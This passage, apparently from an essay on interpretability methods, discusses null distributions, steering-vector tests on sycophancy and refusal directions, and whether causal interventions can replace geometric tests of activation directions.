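Random weights aren't a suitable null for every statistic. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measures how gradients line up with a direction in a model's parameter space. It rejects random weights because gradients in a randomly initialized network are orders of magnitude larger, so the comparison would reflect "the numerics of a broken network". It uses random directions in the trained network instead.

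The hypothesis under test also depends on when a researcher randomizes the data. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) discusses decoders that reconstruct features of a sound from brain recordings. If researchers train a decoder normally and then misalign its output with the sound, they test whether the reconstruction is related to the sound. If they train the decoder on misaligned recordings and test it on aligned ones, they test whether it learned anything beyond its built-in tendencies. Similarly, for a classifier trained on activations, shuffling the labels before training gives a different null from shuffling them only at the test stage.

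### Must a result beat the strictest null?

Some researchers accept a claim only if they can reject every null, as Kendiukhov did in the strictest stage of the 141-hypothesis screen. This rule is sound for a claim that excludes several rival explanations, since the claim is false if any of them is sufficient. The researcher doesn't need to correct for the number of nulls. A false positive requires rejecting all of them, including the true one, and a valid 5% test rejects a true null at most 5% of the time. The rule also prevents researchers from picking a lenient null after seeing the results.

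The main drawback of requiring every test to reject its null is lower power. If three independent tests each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that all three detect it is only 51%. A single badly chosen null can also determine the outcome.

*SteerCheck* shows how hard such a failure can be to interpret. It tested a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with users' false statements. The vector's average effect had to beat those of 320 directions from each of three nulls, all scaled to disturb unrelated outputs equally. None of the isotropic directions, or those from the subspace of the top eight principal axes, had as large an effect. The third null randomly flipped the sign of each prompt pair's difference before averaging. Four of its directions had larger effects than the vector, so the vector missed the 1% threshold with a p-value of 0.016.

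All four had a cosine above 0.80 with the vector under test, so they were close to copies of it. This happens because the differences between paired prompts have much in common. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$, and $u$ the direction of their average. After random reversals of $n$ differences, the average has a component along $u$ with a standard deviation of $\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square. Its length is about $\mathrm{rms}(|d_i|)/\sqrt{n}$. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ cancels, so the cosine with $u$ has a standard deviation of about

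$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(|d_i|)}.$$

In this case $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for isotropic directions. Adding more pairs wouldn't reduce the standard deviation. The surrogates' resemblance to the real vector doesn't by itself invalidate the p-value, but it makes it difficult to show with this test that the vector is special. *SteerCheck* recommends reporting $A$ and the distribution of these cosines with the p-value.

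The full rule in *SteerCheck* also required good results among the prompts that responded worst, and the vector failed this requirement against all three nulls. A positive control, a direction for continuing English text in French, passed the full rule in two models. Still, the power of the worst-case requirement is unknown, and *SteerCheck* treats the failure as a lack of evidence for a specific effect, not as evidence against one.

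A researcher can instead report the result under each null and interpret the pattern, as *Recommendations for spatial nulls* suggests for brain maps. For example, Quigley found that the most-linked word in Word2Vec had 8.5 standard deviations more links than expected when he shuffled each coordinate separately, but only 2.6 more than expected from Gaussian vectors with the same covariance. Together, the two results suggest that covariance produces most of the hub, which readers would miss if they were told only that it failed a strict rule with a threshold of 3.

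A researcher who reports a pattern of results across nulls can still interpret it favourably, by emphasizing the nulls that the result beat and explaining away the others. There also isn't always a single strictest null, because nulls may preserve different properties, as the covariance-matched and marginal-permuted nulls do.

Researchers should report the results for every null, since this taklittle effort and shows which explanations remain. The strict rule is appropriate for the main claim if the researcher fixes the list of nulls in advance and includes only those that represent a real rival explanation and leave a positive control detectable. In the politeness example, the claim of alignment should depend on beating the template null, which represents an obvious rival explanation. Beating the isotropic null should not count as evidence, because that null represents no plausible explanation.

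### Can an intervention replace a geometric test?

Another objection is that researchers should change a model's activations and observe its behaviour instead of refining tests of angles. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues that a high cosine between a learned direction and a known feature doesn't show that changing activations along that direction affects behaviour as the direction's label implies. Showing that requires "an intervention, not another measurement of the same representation". *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer* (2026) notes that two networks can have similar representations but use them differently.

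Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested the link directly with four models and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. He computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour, added one behaviour's direction to the activations and measured the change in another behaviour. The cosine between the two directions was a significant but modest predictor of this transfer. A cosine of 0.3 between politeness and formality would therefore be a poor guide to how much more formal the model becomes when steered towards politeness.

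The effect could be larger than the cosine suggests. In *SteerCheck*, directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the steering vector had on average 73% of its effect, and directions with a cosine near zero had 29%. These averages combine different kinds of direction and come from one behaviour in one layer, so they don't give a general conversion from cosine to effect.

Interventions can also test whether a shape affects behaviour, which comparing distances with surrogates cannot do. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved shape they form instead of in a straight line, and argues that this establishes a causal link between the shape and behaviour.

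Interventions also need nulls. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering Llama-3.1-8B along a harmfulness direction switched 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal, which looked like a causal effect. He later compared the harmfulness direction with 20 random directions of the same length. In that test, the harmfulness direction switched no replies, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 61% at one strength and 83% at another. The share of switched replies was therefore not evidence that the harmfulness direction was special.

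An intervention on a feature can change a model's output even if the model doesn't use that feature. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with one direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The paper adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections and therefore can't affect the output. Suppose a researcher picks the direction halfway between the two and replaces one sentence's value along it with another's. If the subjects differ in gender, this also moves the activation along the verb direction, so swapping "man" for "woman" seems to turn "is" into "are".

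Sutter and colleagues found such false features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that the right behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A more flexible search method is more likely to find a false feature. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that flexible nonlinear maps can match an algorithm to networks that don't solve the task.

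Interventions may also create activations that the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods often do this. These activations are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but they can trigger pathways that are normally inactive.

An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which two units copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing one unit doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. A researcher who tested only that unit might conclude that it plays no part, although it carries the information and would be sufficient on its own.

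An intervention therefore can't replace a geometric test of a geometric claim. If steering towards politeness made the model's replies more formal, the politeness and formality directions might still be perpendicular in the layer under study, because later layers could connect them. Nor would a cosine that was significant against every null show that the model uses the alignment. The sentence from step 1 determines which test the researcher needs, and a claim that the model uses a shared direction needs both.

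To test that claim, the researcher could add the politeness direction to the activations for new prompts and measure how formal the replies become. The researcher should compare this effect with those of random directions that disturb unrelated outputs as much as the politeness direction does, and with those of directions from the template-restricted shuffle. If the directions from the shuffle made the replies just as formal, the effect would not be evidence that politeness itself was responsible.
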